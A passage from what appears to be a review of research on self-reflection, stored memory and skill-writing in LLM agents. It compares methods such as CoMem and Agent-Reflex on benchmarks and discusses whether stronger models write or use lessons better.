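| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Predicting an explanation and the expert's action | New rooms, missing tools, other question sets | Gains of 0.7 to 9.4 points |
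| Light and colleagues | Predicting the model's own explanation | New tasks in the same domain only | Gain of 5.0 points on SWE-bench Verified |

*Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared stored and trained reflection on the same model, Qwen3-8B. Across five tests of tool use, the model averaged 40.2 without memory, 37.9 with ExpeL's stored insights, 44.7 with Reflexion and 58.6 after being trained to recover from failures. The training material included 1,170 recovery rules drawn from successes and failures of nine models in simulated environments where tools sometimes broke. The stored lessons had no such preparation. Another version of Qwen3-8B, trained in many simulated environments but not on reflection, averaged 53.6, so most of the gain may come from extensive practice with tools.

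### A trained memory that reads old cases

A trained reflector can also work from stored records. *CoMem* (Shen, Shen and Yao, October 2026) first collects the model's own failures on training problems, including the repair if a later attempt succeeded. For a new problem, it retrieves one repaired and one unrepaired failure from similar problems. A trained copy of the model reads them and lists ways an attempt at the new problem might go wrong. The original model reads this list before its first attempt, and a new list based on different cases before each retry.

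CoMem needs no stronger teacher because it trains a copy of a model on lists that the original model wrote while reading retrieved cases. The researchers removed generic advice from the lists before training.

With Qwen3-8B, CoMem solved 59.7% of LiveCodeBench's programming problems. ParamMem, which gives the solver retrieved solutions and a trained model's advice side by side, solved 56.4%, and Reflexion solved 50.4%. Qwen3-8B alone solved 41.0%, but it had only one attempt, while the other methods could retry after feedback. On the other four benchmarks, CoMem led ParamMem by 1.0 to 2.1 points.

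Shen and colleagues also tested CoMem on problems from outside its training sets. A memory trained on short programming exercises raised success to 50.2% on BigCodeBench-Hard, where programs must combine several software libraries, compared with 45.5% for ParamMem. CoMem led by 2.2 and 5.6 points on two mathematics competitions, but each has only 30 problems. It was 0.6 points behind on questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles. The main comparison doesn't include an untrained model that reads the same retrieved cases, so it can't show how much the training contributed. The training made the warnings more varied, which may keep an agent from fixating on one explanation of its failure.

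### Do stronger models write better lessons?

A model needs some ability before reflection helps. The weak starchat-beta gained nothing from Reflexion in 2023, and Bensal and colleagues found that models with half a billion to a billion parameters could hardly reflect usefully. Above that level, stronger models don't reliably write better lessons.

*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (May 2026) provides the broadest evidence. Six models attempted training tasks in five domains: household tasks, spreadsheets, software repair, web search and tool use. Five of the models then wrote skills from each model's attempts, and each model attempted held-out tasks using the skills written from its own attempts. Skills helped in 75% of the 150 combinations of writer, user and domain, and did harm in nearly all the rest. The table shows the changes averaged over the five domains.

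| Model | Average gain from skills it wrote | Average gain when it used skills |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1 points | 4.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.1 points | 2.6 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8 points | 1.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.1 points | 3.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 1.3 points | 1.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | could not follow the format | 0.9 points |

The two smaller commercial models wrote more helpful skills than their larger counterparts. On spreadsheets, GPT-5.4 solved the most tasks by itself but wrote the least helpful skills. Other studies disagree on whether stronger models write better skills. *WikiSkill* (2026) also finds that they don't necessarily, but in *Program-Aided Patchable Skill Evolution* (2026), the strongest of three models wrote the best skills for all three. In *Work2Skill* (2026), GPT-5.5 and the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B both wrote skills from recordings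 of people using computers. GPT-5.5's skills were better for both models, and GPT-5.5 solved six more of 64 tasks with its own skills than with Qwen3.5-9B's.

Some of the disagreement may arise because the same model often makes the attempts and writes the lessons from them. A weak model makes more mistakes, so its attempts offer more material for lessons. *SkillMentor* (2026) tested eight models in every pairing and found that skills learned from a weaker model's attempts worked well for stronger models, while skills learned from a stronger model's attempts helped weaker models less than skills learned from their own attempts. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) also found weaker models to be the better source, but combining attempts from several models worked better still, leading to 73.1% accuracy compared with 36.0% to 59.4% from any single model.

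A strong model may also leave out of its lessons steps that it takes without being told, as GPT-6 Astra did with the robot's gripper. In *SkillRevise* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 solved 33 of 57 tasks with GPT-5.5's skills, up from 16, but the weaker Qwen 3.6 Plus improved only from 6 to 11. With skills revised separately for each model, Opus solved 41 and Qwen 26. Similarly, Qwen3.5-4B reached 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified when Light and colleagues trained it on its own explanations, but 46.0% when they trained it on GPT-6 Luna's.

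The evidence that stronger models use lessons better is more consistent. In the table above, GPT-5.4 gained the most from skills, and the weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained the least. *WikiSkill* found that larger Qwen models got more out of the same skills because they followed the procedures more reliably through long tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception, since it gained little despite being one of the strongest models in the study that tested it. Weaker models can also produce skills that help stronger ones. Skills from Qwen3.5-4B raised Gemini 3.5 Flash from 33.0% to 67.5% on a set of mathematics problems. In *Search2Skill* (2026), skills collected by an 8-billion-parameter model helped a 14-billion-parameter model almost as much as they helped a 4-billion-parameter model.

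On a fixed set of tasks, a stronger model has fewer failures for lessons to repair. Gemini 3.1 Pro already solved 87.6% of the household tasks, and skills made almost no difference there. But lessons can still help strong models on tasks they fail. Hippo's lessons removed more than a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining failures on SWE-bench Verified. *AgentAssemble* (2026) used GPT-6.1 Sol's attempts to refine a skill for assembling 3D models of objects with moving parts, then gave it to four AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5. The refined skill improved all four by similar amounts over the starting version. The pass rate of GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the four with either version, rose from 43.3% to 71.7%.
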